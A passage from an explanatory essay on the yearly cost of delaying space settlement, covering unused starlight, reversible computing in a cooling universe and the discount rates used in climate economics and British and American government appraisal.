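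Ord estimates that the stars in the affectable universe together emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or 1.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules a year. He puts the region's total energy at about 10⁷⁰ joules. Most of this is dark energy, which nobody knows how to use. The remaining 3 × 10⁶⁹ joules or so is almost entirely the mass of matter. Ord expects stars to radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their own mass, which is less than 0.001 per cent of all matter, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴ joules.

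He doesn't turn these figures into a yearly loss, but the arithmetic is short. If only starlight is usable, a year's delay wastes

(1.3 × 10⁵⁴) ÷ (3 × 10⁶⁴) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹

of the supply. That is a little over a fifth of λ, so the two losses together come to about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. If a civilisation could turn all matter into energy, the same year of light would be only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its supply.

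Other possibilities lie in between. Matter that spirals into a black hole heats up and shines. Ord notes that this turns 5.7 per cent of its mass into light, at least 57 times the share that stars radiate. But 98 per cent of matter is dark matter or thin plasma between the galaxies, and may be impossible to use. The table applies the same arithmetic to each case.

| Usable energy | Yearly loss from unused starlight | Compared with λ |
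|---|---|---|
| Starlight only | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | about a fifth |
| Stars dropped into black holes | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | about 1/260 |
| All matter except dark matter and intergalactic plasma | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 1/9,000 |
| All matter | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 1/450,000 |

Ord concludes that unused starlight would be insignificant if a civilisation could harness any reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) agree in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculating that a star like the Sun radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its lifetime. Burning also turns hydrogen into heavier elements, which may make better computers. Black holes remove more building material, about 2.5 per cent of the matter that goes into stars, but a civilisation might still be able to extract energy from them.

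### Checking the estimate

Astronomers have measured most of the quantities in this calculation. *The Cosmic Energy Inventory*, by Fukugita and Peebles, estimates the average density of about 40 forms of energy and gives the brightness of galaxies per unit of volume in three colour bands. Multiplying each brightness by the volume of the affectable universe, and assuming that galaxies are roughly the colour of the Sun, gives between 3 and 5 × 10⁴⁶ watts, which agrees well with Ord's figure.

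The total amount of starlight is much less certain. In the inventory, the starlight now crossing space has energy equal to about 0.07 per cent of the mass-energy of all stars and their remnants. If stars will never radiate more than 0.1 per cent of that mass-energy, roughly three quarters of the supply has already gone. A year's light would then be about four times as large a share of what is left, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly as much as λ.

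But the limit of 0.1 per cent looks too low. Expansion weakens light, so the light in space today carries less energy than stars have emitted. The inventory's entries for the energy released by fusion so far add up to about 0.2 per cent of the mass now in stars and remnants. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, and new ones will keep forming, so the remaining supply could be several times Ord's total. The figure of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

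### Collecting light until the stars go out

Dividing this year's light by all future light also ignores travel time. A civilisation can't collect light from a galaxy until it reaches that galaxy. If it sets out a year later, it therefore loses a year of the galaxy's light at the time of arrival, which for a distant galaxy may be billions of years from now.

Ord has a second model that allows for this. Suppose settlers spread out at the speed of light and collect all the starlight in the region they have reached, until the stars go out T years from now. After t years, the region's volume is proportional to t³, and so is the light they collect each year. Adding up the yearly amounts gives a total proportional to T⁴. A year's delay leaves T − 1 years for collecting, and because the total depends on the fourth power of the time available, it falls by a fraction of

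4/T

At the speed of light, the final radius R in light years equals T in years, so the loss is also 4/R. The formula for λ, 3/R, includes only the loss from settlers reaching a smaller volume. The remaining 1/R comes from having less time to collect light there.

If R is 16.7 billion light years, the loss is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, a third more than λ. One percentage point of existential risk would then be worth about 42 million years of delay instead of 56 million.

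The model is greatly simplified, since settlers would actually cover less and less of the comoving grid each year as space expanded, and stars would fade gradually instead of going out together. The result also depends on when useful starlight ends. If it ended in 5 billion years, the loss from a year's delay would be 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. If it lasted a trillion years, settlers would have reached almost everything they could long before the end, and the loss would fall back to nearly 3/R.

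### Fixed and movable endings

Both versions assume that the stars burn out on the same date whenever settlement begins. Ord examines this kind of assumption in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where he draws the future as a curve. Its height is the value achieved each year, and the area under it is the total value, without discounting later value.

A one-year delay repeats the present year and makes everything after it happen a year later. If the end date is fixed, the delay cuts off what would have been the final year. The net loss is the value of that final year minus the value of the extra year at today's level.

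The height of the curve at the end therefore matters most. In the starlight model, settlers collect four times as much in the final year as in an average year, which also gives the loss of 4/T. With a constant population, as in the reconstruction of Bostrom's exchange, the final year is an average one and the loss is 1/T. If value kept growing by 1 per cent a year until the end, the final year would contain about 1 per cent of all value, and a year's delay would lose as much value as one percentage point of risk. Ord thinks such growth is unlikely to last over the very long run.

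The answer changes if a delay also postpones the end of civilisation. Suppose that, at the current pace of progress, people will invent something in 300 years that destroys civilisation. If they delay all progress by a year, the destruction comes a year later. Civilisation loses nothing and gains a year at the present level. By the same reasoning, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives faster progress a negative value if it brings the end forward.

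Ord (2024) argues in *On the value of advancing progress* that people know too little about how progress affects the date of extinction to be confident that speeding it up is good. He suggests learning more about that connection, or changing which kinds of progress come first.

Stars burn out and galaxies recede on a schedule that human progress doesn't affect, so both set fixed deadlines. A civilisation that lived on stored matter would instead run out of fuel a certain number of years after it began, so starting later would mean ending later. By delaying, it would lose only the matter and energy that escaped in the meantime. Inside the galaxies it could still reach, the fraction lost might be as little as 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year.

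### Saving energy for a colder universe

Stored energy might even become more useful with time, because some computing takes less energy when the universe is colder. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is a physical constant and T here means the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Erasing a bit lowers the entropy, or disorder, of the memory, so entropy has to rise by at least as much somewhere else. A colder absorber takes up the same entropy with less heat. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, so that it can retrace every step, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors.

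Background radiation from the early universe now keeps space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and this radiation cools as space expands. Ord calculates that in about 500 billion years its temperature will be a trillionth of what it is now, so a joule could erase a trillion times as many bits. After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature of space will settle at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, because the event horizon gives off faint radiation that doesn't cool. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today.

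Sandberg and colleagues use this gain to suggest why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Early civilisations may have spread out to secure matter and then shut down until the universe was cold enough, much as some animals aestivate, or sleep through a hot season. They estimate that the energy in the Earth's mass alone could eventually support more computing than burning the whole observable universe would today.

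Once cosmic distances double every 12 billion years, the background temperature will halve over the same period, so the amount of computation that stored energy can power will grow by a fraction of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. A civilisation that waited at home would lose access to galaxies at three times that rate. If it settled them first and then waited, it could keep the galaxies and still benefit from the lower temperature.

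It would also have little reason to begin computing early. The gain from waiting is exponential, so energy used even a hundred billion years before the end of the wait would yield only a tiny fraction of the computation it could yield later. The temperature eventually stops falling, and waiting beyond that point would bring no further gain.

The practical gain could be far below 10³⁰. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that quantum effects would cause more errors than heat does below about 10⁻⁸ degrees, a temperature the universe will reach in some 270 billion years. At the coldest temperatures, a computer the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Ord treats the whole gain as an upper bound, because it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably in such cold.

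Waiting also requires a very low risk of losing the stored resources. If the yearly chance of losing them is one in a billion, the chance of keeping them for 1.4 trillion years is about 10⁻⁶⁰⁸, and a gain of 10³⁰ can't make up for that. At a constant hazard rate, waiting the full time is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of loss is below about one in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a civilisation could keep adding backup copies to lower its yearly risk over time. They also argue that impatience need not rule out waiting, because a civilisation that had shut itself down would experience the trillion years as an instant. That argument works for someone who discounts by experienced time, but with even a tiny rate of pure time preference per calendar year, the far-off computing would be worth almost nothing.

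### Why waiting for the cold may gain nothing

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that Sandberg and colleagues' case for waiting rests on the mistaken assumption that a computer must release entropy into the background radiation. The universe is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy and can absorb more.

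The relevant resource is negentropy, the difference between the entropy a system has and the most it could have at the same energy. Bennett and colleagues illustrate it with two bodies at different temperatures. An engine running on the heat flowing between them can erase bits and put the entropy into the colder body until the temperatures are equal. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, and the number of erasures depends only on how far from equilibrium the bodies were at the start. The background radiation plays no part, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

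The temperature of the background matters only after a civilisation has used up all these differences and everything it controls is equally warm. Its one remaining source of power is then the contrast between its own warm matter and the cold sky. For a body at temperature T₁ and a background at T₂, Bennett and colleagues show that the number of possible erasures is proportional to

T₁/T₂ − 1 − ln(T₁/T₂)

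With the body at 300 degrees above absolute zero and the background at 3, this comes to about 94. If the civilisation waits until the background has cooled to 0.003 degrees, it comes to about 100,000, so waiting is worthwhile at this stage. A civilisation that uses up the temperature difference while the background is at 3 degrees, then exploits each tiny further drop as it happens, gains almost nothing more because the body is never much warmer than the sky.

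Even then, a civilisation could put off the need to wait. It could enclose some background radiation in an insulated container, which would then be a second body at a different temperature, and run an engine between the two. It would keep control of any entropy it put into the container, so it could reverse the process later. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has a reason to wait only after it has taken over all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it.

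Their objection seems right about the present universe, where hot stars shine into cold space and vast amounts of matter are out of equilibrium. It is less certain that any gain from waiting will remain at the end. The original paper didn't specify a model, so Bennett and colleagues had to build their own, though Sandberg confirmed that their summary of his argument was fair. They warn that the reachable background may contain too few photons to act as an unlimited absorber, which would undermine both the original argument and their reply.

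Both papers favour securing matter early. Sandberg and colleagues want a civilisation to expand before it shuts down, and Bennett and colleagues regard the cooling sky as an extra reason to take control of matter, even inert matter. Some goals might also require moving the matter. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that settlers could send home about 2,700 times the mass of a supercluster before cosmic expansion made the journey impossible, but they would use up more than nine tenths of the reachable mass in the process. If what a civilisation values depends on contact between its parts, it would gain little from settling galaxies that it can't bring together, and most of λ would not count as a loss.

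For a civilisation that does value separate settlements, delay in securing galaxies causes a loss of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year on either account. Delay in using matter it has already secured causes almost no loss if Bennett and colleagues are right, and a gain of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ a year if Sandberg and colleagues are right. Starlight is an exception, because securing a star doesn't stop it burning. A civilisation that could use only starlight would have to collect and store it, or lose it while waiting.

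## Discount rates in climate economics and government appraisal

Each year of delay in settling space loses a few parts in ten billion of the resources within reach, counting both the galaxies that recede and the starlight that goes unused. Governments discount the future at a few per cent a year, a rate around a hundred million times as high. Much of the gap comes from things that λ doesn't measure, such as how rich later generations will be. The rest comes from pure time preference, which economists and philosophers have disputed for almost a century.

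### The argument against pure time preference

Ramsey thought a positive ρ was a mistake. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, though he also worked out how much a society that discounted them would save.

Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit defended his view in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They went through the usual reasons for discounting and argued that each concerns something that only roughly correlates with time. Uncertainty is the clearest example, since forecasts tend to be worse for distant dates and a benefit promised for 2200 may never arrive. An analyst should account for this by multiplying the benefit by its probability. A fixed annual discount rate understates distant effects that are nearly certain, such as the radioactivity of buried nuclear waste.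 It also treats a harm that does occur as if it mattered less to the people who suffer it.

They answer the argument from investment returns in a similar way. The argument is that £1 million of damage in 100 years should count as £7,600 now, because £7,600 invested today at 5 per cent a year grows to about £1 million in a century. This holds only if somebody invests the money, keeps it invested for the century and pays it to the people harmed. If the present generation spends it instead, later people bear the damage without compensation.

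The argument from family ties is harder to dismiss. Most people think they may do more for their children than for strangers, and perhaps a little more for their grandchildren than for more distant descendants. Cowen and Parfit accept part of this, but such a discount ought to level off, since someone living in 800 years is no more a stranger to us than someone living in 400. At a steady 1 per cent, the earlier person would still count for 55 times as much as the later one. Family ties also don't excuse harming strangers, and leaving later people a hotter climate harms them. Beard and Kaczmarek's appeal to special duties therefore supports a concern for the future that declines and then levels off more easily than it supports a constant yearly discount rate.

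### What its defenders say

Arrow accepted that Ramsey's position was the impartial one, but denied that morality demands so much impartiality. In *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), he argued that a person may give some extra weight to their own life, and that a generation may do the same. This seems to match what most people believe they owe to others. But it only supports giving the present generation more weight than later ones, and gives no reason to give people born in 2300 more weight than people born in 2400.

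Governments defend discounting on the more practical ground that their citizens are impatient. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's guide to judging spending proposals, justifies discounting by saying that people generally prefer to have benefits sooner and costs later. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion published in November 2026, Matthew Taylor gives the everyday examples of children counting the days to a birthday and adults putting off the dentist even when waiting may make things worse. A government that answers to its citizens has some reason to respect such preferences.

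But these are mostly preferences about different dates in one person's life, and they are little help in deciding how to weigh one person against another. They aren't uniform even within a life. Taylor's colleague Hayden Holmes says that many people would accept slightly poorer health today in return for better health later. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change*, a notice about British transport appraisal, calls pure time preference difficult to defend for schemes that last more than 50 years and affect people who are not yet alive, and explains why analysts should also test such schemes with ρ at zero.

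### Stern and Nordhaus

The dispute became practical in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government. He estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5 per cent of world output every year from now on, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1 per cent. Stern set ρ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1. With growth of about 1.3 per cent, the Ramsey formula gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent.

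William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the first models to combine the climate with the economy, argued in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) that Stern's case for drastic, immediate cuts depended on that low rate. His own model had a ρ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2, which give a discount rate of 5.5 per cent at 2 per cent growth. £100 of damage a century from now would count as £25 today at Stern's rate and 41 pence at Nordhaus's.

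Pure time preference (ρ) accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates. The growth term accounts for the other 2.7, because Nordhaus expected faster growth and gave less weight to gains for people who would be richer (a higher η). Someone who shared Stern's impartiality between generations could still arrive at Nordhaus's 5.5 per cent, with ρ at 0.1 per cent, growth at 2 per cent and η at 2.7.

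Nordhaus criticized the low ρ itself with a thought experiment in which scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will cut consumption by 0.1 per cent every year from 2200 onwards. With Stern's values, it would be worth making a single payment of 56 per cent of a year's world consumption to remove the wrinkle today.

The calculation is simple when η is 1, because a given percentage loss then matters equally to rich and poor. Each year's loss counts as 0.001. Discounted at a ρ of 0.001 and summed forever, the losses total 1, and the 193-year delay reduces this to e^(−0.193), or 0.82. Giving up a fraction x of this year's consumption reduces welfare by −ln(1 − x), which equals 0.82 when x is 0.56. With Nordhaus's values, the same wrinkle would be worth about 0.003 per cent of a year's consumption.

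Substituting λ for Stern's ρ raises the total from 0.82 to 5.6 million, so it would be worth giving up practically everything this year to remove the wrinkle. The total is so large because using λ as the only discount rate assumes that the damage, and people to suffer it, will last for billions of years.

Dasgupta pressed the objection about excessive saving against Stern. In a simple economy where investment earns a return of r, the ideal share of output to save is

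(r − ρ)/(ηr)

With r at 4 per cent and Stern's values, the optimal saving rate is 97.5 per cent, which no society would accept. Raising ρ to 1.5 per cent would reduce it to 62.5 per cent, while keeping Stern's ρ and raising η to 2 would reduce it to 49 per cent. The absurd result is therefore at least as strong evidence against Stern's η as against his ρ.

### Reading the rate from markets

Nordhaus chose ρ and η together so that his model would reproduce the returns investors actually earn. If a government takes money out of investments that earn 5.5 per cent and puts it into a project that earns 2 per cent, people in the future end up poorer than if it had left the money alone. On this view, a discount rate describes the alternatives open to the present generation, and economists should not replace it with a moral opinion.

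The argument is strong when the government could choose the better investment and pass on the proceeds. That is doubtful over several centuries, for the reason Cowen and Parfit gave. Market rates also reflect the saving and borrowing of people alive now, most of whom are thinking about their own retirement or their children.

Markets don't supply a single rate either. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study commissioned by the British Treasury, reports that inflation-linked government bonds yielded between 1.7 and 2.2 per cent above inflation in June 2026, depending on when they fell due. It puts the extra return on British shares at about 5 per cent. An economist who reads the rate from safe bonds will get one not far above Stern's 1.4 per cent, and one who reads it from shares will get more than Nordhaus's 5.5. The choice depends on how risky the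 benefits are, which is separate from how late they come.

### What economists recommend

Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals to find out how far experts disagree (*Discounting Disentangled*, 2018). They asked each economist what overall rate they would recommend for long-term public projects, and asked separately about its components, including ρ, η, growth and the return on safe investments.

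The mean answer for ρ was 1.1 per cent and the median 0.5 per cent. The mean was higher because a minority gave high figures. Zero was the most common answer, but most respondents chose a higher rate, so neither Stern's side nor Nordhaus's can claim the profession's support on this point.

The respondents agreed more about the overall rate. The median was 2 per cent, which more than three quarters of them found acceptable. Most didn't get their recommended rate by putting their own answers into the simple Ramsey formula. People who disagreed about the ethics could still settle on similar numbers, much as Stern would have ended up close to Nordhaus if he had used a higher η. The survey is good evidence of what discounting experts would tolerate in a government manual, but weaker evidence about whether lateness matters morally, because publishing in economics journals doesn't especially qualify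 a person to judge that.

### Extinction as a reason to discount

Like Ramsey, Stern did not discount benefits merely because they come later, so his pure time preference was strictly zero. His 0.1 per cent a year was a hazard rate, h, which allows for the chance that a catastrophe ends humanity before the benefits arrive. At that rate, humanity has a 90.5 per cent chance of lasting another century and a 37 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years.

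This is the closest precedent for λ among the rates in mainstream economics. Both figures are empirical, so anyone who rejects either has to offer different evidence.

The evidence for λ is much better, though. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall argued in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) that, because *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, the extinction risk from natural hazards is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, which is 87 times lower than Stern's figure. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total existential risk over the next century, most of it from human activity, at about one in six, equivalent to 0.18 per cent a year and nearly twice Stern's figure. No measurement can settle the size of these risks the way measurements of the expansion rate settle the distance to the event horizon to within a few per cent.

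A constant hazard also has implausible consequences over long periods. Michael Dickens, who has tried to estimate the discount rate a philanthropist should use, calculates that with an extinction risk of 0.2 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving another 10,000 years. Dickens finds it hard to be so confident of extinction in a species that has already lasted 20 times as long, and concludes that the yearly risk is probably either very low already or high for now and due to fall. Humanity's long survival is a doubtful guide to whether a high risk would fall, because for almost all of that time nobody could build a nuclear weapon or engineer a virus.

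Dickens's philanthropist has further reasons to discount, which don't apply to society as a whole. A government may seize a foundation's money, the foundation may collapse, or its later trustees may stop caring about its purpose. Dickens considers an institutional failure rate of about 0.5 per cent a year, based on how often nations cease to exist, and for individual donors the chance of losing their original values might be as high as 10 per cent a year. Opportunities to do good may also become scarcer or more plentiful. These are reasons to spend money earlier or later, but the people a foundation would have helped still exist after it collapses, and their welfare is worth no less.

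Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagree about whether h will ever get close to zero. Pessimists argue that old threats such as nuclear weapons remain, that people keep inventing new ones, and that the knowledge and equipment needed to use them keep getting cheaper. If the hazard never fell below about 1.2 per cent a century, humanity could expect to last only about 8,000 more years. Optimists reply that wealth and technology could protect people against natural disasters and disease, that governments could enforce treaties against the worst weapons, and that settlements far apart in space would be unlikely to perish together.

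The far future keeps a good deal of its weight even if we don't know which side is right. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year for the next century, with an equal chance that it then drops to zero or stays where it is forever. Humanity then has about a 45 per cent chance of surviving a million years. If the optimists have only a 1 in 50 chance of being right, humanity's chance is still about 1.8 per cent. If the hazard were certain to stay at 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 10⁻⁴³⁴. A present hazard of 0.1 per cent therefore justifies discounting at 0.1 per cent for a million years only if we are nearly certain that the danger will never pass.

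### Inside the British rate

British officials have also included a hazard in their discount rate, but a much larger one. From 2003 until 2026, the Treasury told departments to discount at 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years. HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) breaks this into 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 2 per cent for growth and 1 per cent for L, an allowance for "catastrophic" and "systemic" risk.

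It is unclear how much of L reflected the risk of extinction. Freeman and Groom found that the guidance combined existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk of a project becoming obsolete, without stating how much each contributed. If the whole 1 per cent had been an annual chance of extinction, humanity would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, which is far lower than Stern's or even Ord's figure.

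*Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis*, a 2018 report for the Treasury, adds L to pure time preference to get the rate at which wellbeing loses weight. The Treasury applied this rate, 1.5 per cent, to health. An extra year of healthy life does not become less valuable merely because the person is richer, so the health rate omits the growth term. λ also applies to value rather than money, so 1.5 per cent is a better comparison than the headline rate, though it is still about 83 million times as large as λ.

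In late 2025, the Treasury asked Freeman and Groom to review all this. They recommended 3 per cent. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the new headline rate in his autumn Budget, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The table shows how Freeman and Groom arrived at 3 per cent.

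| Component | Former rate | Review's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth (ηg) | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Allowance for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment towards other evidence, such as bond yields | none | 0.125% |
| L | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The reduction does not come from a new view of how much less a benefit should count merely because it arrives later. Freeman and Groom considered only two values of ρ plausible, zero and 0.5 per cent. Some conceptions of welfare require zero and treat fairness between generations as a separate question. Others allow a positive figure, but there is little good evidence of what the public would choose. The research centre CETEx urged the review to choose zero. Freeman and Groom kept 0.5 per cent, citing expert opinion and the best evidence available. They proposed that analysts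 show the undiscounted benefits of very long projects year by year, so that ministers can discuss fairness openly. They also proposed dropping the extra test with ρ at zero.

### Disasters that people survive

L also stays at 1 per cent in the review, but its meaning changes. In *Discounting for environmental accounts* (2016), Freeman and Groom had already defended the 1 per cent "catastrophe" adjustment on grounds other than the Treasury's. They now treat L as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. A new motorway, for example, is probably most useful in a boom, when people are rich and need the help least.

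The size of the premium is a compromise. Theory supports about 0.5 per cent, market returns suggest 1.9 per cent for an average public project, and the people Freeman and Groom surveyed favoured close to 1 per cent. Under this interpretation, no part of L is a probability of extinction, the rate excludes individual mortality, and analysts would account for obsolescence by lowering their forecasts of a project's benefits.

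The risk of extinction raises Stern's discount rate because nobody would be left to benefit. The risk of a deep depression or a war lowers the rate, because people would still be alive but poorer, and anything saved for them would do more good than usual. That risk is a reason to save more, so the review takes half a point off the rate for safe benefits.

Freeman and Groom reduce the rate further for projects whose benefits come mainly in bad times, replacing the 1 per cent premium with −0.5 per cent to give an overall rate of 1.5 per cent. Their examples are preparations for pandemics and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. They add that climate economists have long used the same reasoning to justify cutting emissions. A government that applied one rate to everything would undervalue precautions against disaster, even with "catastrophic risk" included in the rate.

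### Rates that fall over long periods

The British rate has also been lower for more distant years since 2003. Under the former schedule, it fell to 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5 per cent after that. Since 2018, analysts have not counted costs or benefits beyond 125 years. A benefit 100 years away kept 4.9 per cent of its weight under the former schedule, but would have kept 3 per cent at a constant rate. Freeman and Groom's recommended schedule, which falls from 3 to 2.5 and then 2.25 per cent, would raise the benefit's remaining weight to 7.5 per cent.

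The usual justification comes from Martin Weitzman, who argued in 1998 that the far future should be discounted at the lowest plausible rate. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent. After 100 years, a benefit keeps 36.8 per cent of its weight in the first case and 0.7 per cent in the second. The average is 18.7 per cent, which is what a constant rate of 1.7 per cent would give. After 1,000 years, the 5 per cent case adds almost nothing to the average, and the equivalent rate is below 1.1 per cent. The uncertain hazard worked the same way, because the safe future supplied almost all of the average.

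Christian Gollier found in 2004 that the conclusion reverses if an economist asks what a pound today will be worth in the future, instead of what a future pound is worth today. The averages then apply to growing sums, so the higher rate dominates. In the same example, the equivalent rate after 100 years is 4.3 per cent. Most economists who have worked on the puzzle now accept something like Weitzman's result, though for different reasons.

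British data support a gentler decline in the discount rate than the old schedule. Freeman and Groom examined consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too mild and brief to lower the rate much. The possibility of permanently lower growth has a larger effect, reducing the safe rate by about 0.75 percentage points over a century, with little further decline after that. This reduction comes from uncertainty about future wealth, so it would remain even if everyone were certain that humanity would survive.

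For anything beyond 125 years, they recommend a full analysis of who gains and loses instead of a standard rate. Small errors in the rate compound, so a mistake of 0.1 percentage points changes the weight of a benefit by about 10 per cent after a century, but by a factor of 22,000 after 10,000 years. Over the Treasury's 125-year horizon, λ takes away only about one part in 44 million.

### Circular A-4

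American agencies follow Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on appraising regulations. The 2003 edition set a rate of 3 per cent for regulations that mainly affect consumers and 7 per cent for those that mainly displace business investment. For the lower rate, OMB reasoned that the rate at which an average saver discounts future consumption measures society's time preference, and that the return on long-term government debt approximates that rate (quoted in Spackman, 2018). The higher rate was an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital.

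In November 2023, the Biden administration issued a new edition of OMB Circular A-4 with a main rate of 2 per cent, reflecting the lower returns on government debt in recent decades, and allowed the rate to decline for effects far in the future. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing OMB to revoke that edition and restore the previous one, which used rates of 3 and 7 per cent.

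The choice of discount rate greatly affects the present value of distant benefits. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $135,000 today at 2 per cent, $50,000 at 3 per cent and $900 at 7 per cent. Neither OMB's 3 per cent rate nor its 7 per cent rate separates impatience from growth or risk, because market prices already combine them. This makes the American rates harder to compare with λ than the British one.

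### Four rates compared

Some long-term choices, like Ord's gamble on a dangerous technology, can be made without a discount rate because the value of the future cancels. Suppose one policy would raise the chance of surviving the next decade from 80 to 81 per cent, and another would make all life after that decade 1 per cent better. The first multiplies the value of the later future by 81/80, or 1.0125, and the second multiplies it by 1.01, so the first is better whether ρ is zero, 0.1 or 3.5 per cent.

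Decisions about delay need a discount rate, and the table compares possible rates. The first is the former British rate. The second is both the median in Drupp and colleagues' survey and the review's rate for safe benefits. The third is Stern's allowance for extinction. Each rate is constant and compounds continuously, though no government would apply its rate to a million years.

| Rate per year | Half-life | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years | Weight after 1 million years | Ratio to λ |
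|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 20 years | 0.030 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁵²⁰⁰ | about 190 million |
| 2% | 35 years | 0.135 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁶ | about 110 million |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 0.905 | 0.37 | 10⁻⁴³⁴ | about 5.6 million |
| λ | 3.9 billion years | 0.999999982 | 0.99999982 | 0.99982 | 1 |

Britain's new 3 per cent would fall between the first two rows, at about 170 million times λ.

Most of the 3.5 per cent measures things that λ does not. The OECD describes a social discount rate as the rate at which the price of a unit of future consumption falls. The growth term, which makes up 2 of the 3.5 points, depends on how rich future users will be, whereas λ depends only on how much there will be to use. The half point of pure time preference measures impatience, and whatever part of L compensates for variability in a project's outcomes measures risk to that project. The 2 per cent rate also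 includes growth and pure time preference, less the allowance for rare disasters.

Only the chance of extinction combines simply with λ. If settlement begins t years from now, its expected value is multiplied by e^(−ht) because humanity may not last until then, and by e^(−λt) because fewer galaxies will be left, so the two rates add. With Stern's figure, the sum is 0.100000018 per cent a year, and the loss of galaxies accounts for the last two digits. That loss would be the larger part only if the yearly chance of extinction fell below about one in 5.6 billion.

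## Waiting until a dangerous technology is safer

A civilisation that wants to settle space may first have to master a technology that could destroy it. If the technology gets safer with time, waiting lowers the chance of a catastrophe. But with each year of waiting, the civilisation also loses a fraction λ of the reachable galaxies and faces a hazard rate h from other causes. The best length of the wait depends on λ + h, and h is usually far larger than λ.

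### The best length of a wait

Let p₀ be the chance that the technology causes an existential catastrophe if people use it today, and suppose this chance falls at a rate of k a year. After T years it is p₀e^(−kT). Meanwhile, the value of using the technology successfully shrinks at the combined rate r = λ + h. Measured against a certain success today, the expected value of going ahead after T years is

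[1 − p₀e^(−kT)] × e^(−rT)

If the risk has fallen to p, another year of waiting lowers it by about kp. The same year loses a fraction r of the expected value, which is r(1 − p). Waiting pays as long as kp is larger than r(1 − p). The two are equal when p = r/(k + r), and the risk falls to that level after

T = (1/k) ln[p₀(k + r)/r]

years. If T comes out negative, it is best not to wait at all.

The figures in this example are invented. The technology starts with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, so it halves every 14 years.

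| Yearly loss (r) | Best wait | Risk left at the end | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ alone | 343 years | 1 in 280 million | 99.99999% |
| One in a million | 170 years | 1 in 50,000 | 99.98% |
| One in a thousand | 33 years | 2% | 94.9% |
| 1% | none | 10% | 90% |
| 3.5% | none | 10% | 90% |

Waiting is no longer worthwhile once r reaches about 0.56 per cent. At first, a year's wait lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but it also loses a fraction r of the value of success, which has a 90 per cent chance of being achieved. The gain and the loss are equal when r is 0.5 divided by 0.9, or about 0.56 per cent. The last row uses Britain's former discount rate, but most of that rate reflected rising wealth, which r should not include.

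Choosing how long to wait using λ alone, and ignoring h, would be a serious mistake. Suppose people wait 343 years while other dangers carry a one in a thousand chance of extinction each year. They have only a 71 per cent chance of surviving the wait, so they would do better to go ahead immediately and accept the 10 per cent risk. Over the same 343 years, cosmic expansion puts about six in every 100 million reachable galaxies out of reach. In nearly any realistic case, then, the loss from delay depends almost entirely on the hazards people face while they wait, rather than on λ.

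The answer is also sensitive to the two invented figures. With r at one in a thousand, waiting isn't worthwhile if the risk falls by only 0.5 per cent a year, or if it starts at 1 per cent instead of 10. Better measurements of the expansion of space wouldn't settle either figure.

### Risks that build up and risks met once

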